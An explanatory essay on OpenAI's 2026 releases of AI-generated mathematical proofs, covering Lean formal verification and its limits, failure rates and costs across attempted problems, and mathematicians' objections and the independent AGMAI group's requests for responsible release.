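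Someone who knows the subject therefore has to read the statement and its definitions, but not necessarily the proof. How hard this is depends on the theorem. In one of OpenAI's October results, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) note in *On mass-produced math* that the theorem's formal statement takes nine lines and uses the definition of the zeta function in Lean's standard mathematical library, and they see little room for a mismatch.

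OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids, raised more concerns. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time, which answers one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results* (Pearl, 2026) reports that mathematicians who examined the Lean files became concerned that the files established a weaker claim than the one OpenAI had first written. If they are right, the formal proof does not support everything in the paper, though this would not be a flaw in the logic that Lean checked.

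Lean also can't check whether a result is new or interesting. It would have accepted the solutions to Erdős problems that GPT-5 found in the literature, provided they were correct, and it accepts trivial theorems as well as deep ones. Specialists have to judge novelty and importance, which takes time. The computer scientist Henry Yuen had proved a weaker form of one of the results that OpenAI published in August 2026. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, he presumed the new proof was correct because it had a Lean version, but he still needed time to digest it. He could already see that it started where his 2016 paper had stopped and used further techniques to get past the limits of his approach.

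Models have made formally checking a proof much faster. The mathematician Thomas Hales and his collaborators needed more than a decade to formalize his proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, from 26 October 2026, announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company's models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean the next day. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. That conjecture is about how little room a needle needs to turn around, and mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025. Nobody doubts that a theorem like this is important, so the main remaining work is to understand the argument.

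### How many problems did the model try?

A valid proof of the local smoothing theorem is just as useful whether the model found it on its first attempt or its thousandth. But to judge what the model can do with the next problem, readers need to know about its failures as much as its successes.

The failures are easiest to count when outsiders choose the problems. In February 2026, OpenAI ran an internal model on all ten problems in First Proof, a set of research questions that mathematicians had solved but not published. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) reports that OpenAI judged at least five of the ten attempts likely to be correct. OpenAI initially thought a sixth was correct too, but changed its mind after outside comments. The result isn't a clean measure of single attempts, because OpenAI's staff picked the best of several tries for some problems.

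In August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, "a selection of ten results" on problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. OpenAI chose the problems and published only successes. Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI hadn't said how many other problems it had tried without success.

The cost was also unclear. Willison understood it to be less than $2,000 per problem, but a sentence from OpenAI that Zvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* seems to put the total for all ten at roughly $2,000, or $200 each. Both figures cover only the computation needed to find the solutions, not the later work people did with the model to turn its arguments into papers.

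The Navier–Stokes proof was a much larger effort. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Says 10,000 AI Agents Solved $1M Maths Problem* (2026) reports that OpenAI used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or up to 880,000 agent-hours. The computing cost millions of dollars, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, organized into 372 results. It said it had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the model produced a result for about 9% of them. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions to special cases. The full solutions number about 234, or just under 6% of the problems tried.

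Leech and colleagues contrast the 9% with a rate of 45% from an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two rates probably come from different sets of problems, so the drop doesn't mean that the model got worse. A company could raise its success rate by leaving out the hardest problems. A rate of 9% on major open problems is remarkable by earlier standards, but readers can't use it to predict the rate on another list unless they know how OpenAI chose this one.

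OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If the failed problems used as much computation on average, OpenAI spent about 12,000 hours in total, or 32 hours for each of the 372 results. Each result would then cost about $1,100 to $11,000. That is still very cheap for a solution to an open problem, but about eleven times the advertised average.

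Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That suggests little human help, but OpenAI published the prompts for only ten proofs, so readers can't check whether the other prompts contained useful hints. The theorem about the zeta function, perhaps the most celebrated result in the release, didn't come from the standard procedure. Leech and colleagues infer that it needed far more than three hours of computation.

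### When failures affect correctness

The number of attempts also matters when nobody has checked the proofs. If a model solves 300 problems out of 4,000 and writes a convincing but wrong proof for 2% of the other 3,700, its developer would have 374 apparent solutions, and 74 of them, or about one in five, would be wrong. If the model had tried only 600 problems and solved the same 300, the same error rate would produce six wrong proofs among 306 apparent solutions. A reader who sees only the apparent solutions can't tell these two cases apart.

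A complete Lean proof removes this problem, unless the formal statement doesn't match the original. But according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), only 300 of the October manuscripts had one, about 42% of the 719 left after OpenAI removed three over a sign error. OpenAI warned in the release notes that results without a Lean version might contain errors. In the first four days alone, up to 10 October, people also found errors in 14 other papers, which OpenAI repaired. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for mathematics at this level.

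Some of the results also depend on others. The model's answer to a version of Hilbert's tenth problem is that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. The 62-page proof relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If either turned out to be wrong, the proof would fail, even if its 62 pages contained no mistake.

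### Criticism of the releases, and OpenAI's reply

Mathematicians objected more often to how OpenAI released its results than to the mathematics. After the August release, some experts accused the company of research misconduct, Howlett reported in Scientific American (*OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). In September, researchers at New York University and Anthropic alleged that OpenAI had taken advantage of leaked details of their work on Navier–Stokes. A Lean proof can't help settle an accusation like that, because it doesn't record where the ideas came from.

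On 21 September, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* announced that the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof had resolved more than 100 other long-standing problems, but gave no details. Anyone working on a well-known problem now had reason to wonder whether OpenAI's model had already solved it.

OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group, AGMAI, instead. Its nine unpaid members included the Fields medallists Timothy Gowers, Martin Hairer and Edward Witten. AGMAI asked mathematicians what responsible release would require and received more than 600 replies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) set out the group's recommendations on 29 September, a week before OpenAI's large release.

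| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release of 6 October |
|---|---|
| Publish the prompts and a summary of the reasoning for every result | Both for ten results |
| Give the time and cost for every result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computation |
| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 tried, 372 results |
| Formalize proofs as far as possible | Lean proofs for about 42% of manuscripts |
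| Use a repository that no AI lab controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository |
| Cite related work and write readable papers | A promise to improve both in future releases |
| Fund efforts to understand the results | A promise of workshops, conferences and special programmes |
| Stop testing advanced problems on private models | Declined |

OpenAI defended refusing the last request by saying that testing internal models on mathematics helps it develop better tools for scientists, and that it was working to release the model responsibly. This is a reasonable argument for running the tests, since a developer needs to know what a model can do before selling it, but a weaker one for announcing results while nobody else can use the model. AGMAI had asked labs not to treat mathematical results as marketing.

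In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had revealed nothing about the model's design, training or failure rate. The complaint about the failure rate was too strong, because OpenAI had given the number of problems it tried. But Marcus was right that outsiders couldn't tell how well the model's success would carry over to fields where no program can check the answers.

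Many mathematicians' deeper objection was that solving problems isn't the main purpose of their work. More than two dozen Fields medallists had signed an open letter warning that the race to solve problems threatened the purpose of mathematical research. AGMAI's principles likewise put human understanding first. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reported that mathematicians were divided between excitement and alarm, including about the future value of graduate study. Most of the work of checking and explaining hundreds of papers also fell to people who hadn't asked for them.

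On 26 October, OpenAI changed its approach for the local smoothing proof and two other results. It described the manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and said it wasn't seeking academic credit. It asked outside experts, whom it called shepherds, to organize groups to work through each result, and acknowledged that choosing the shepherds gave some researchers an early advantage. OpenAI's chief executive accepted that AI was disrupting mathematics but said the work had to continue (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*). In November, *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (Hindustan Times, 2026) still found that the company's lack of transparency was causing problems.

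Meanwhile, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry had met at Harvard to discuss how their field should adapt to AI. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing mathematical practice and that subject experts guide the construction of shared libraries. Formal statements depend on the definitions in those libraries, so expert guidance would make mismatches like the one suspected in the Navier–Stokes proof less likely.

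The shepherds' groups chose different ways to publish. The mathematicians published their Lean-checked proof of local smoothing immediately. The physicists, whose result concerns the quantum theory of the forces inside atomic nuclei, withheld the model's text and decided to write the paper themselves. OpenAI had announced the physics result as a discovery before outsiders had a proof to check.
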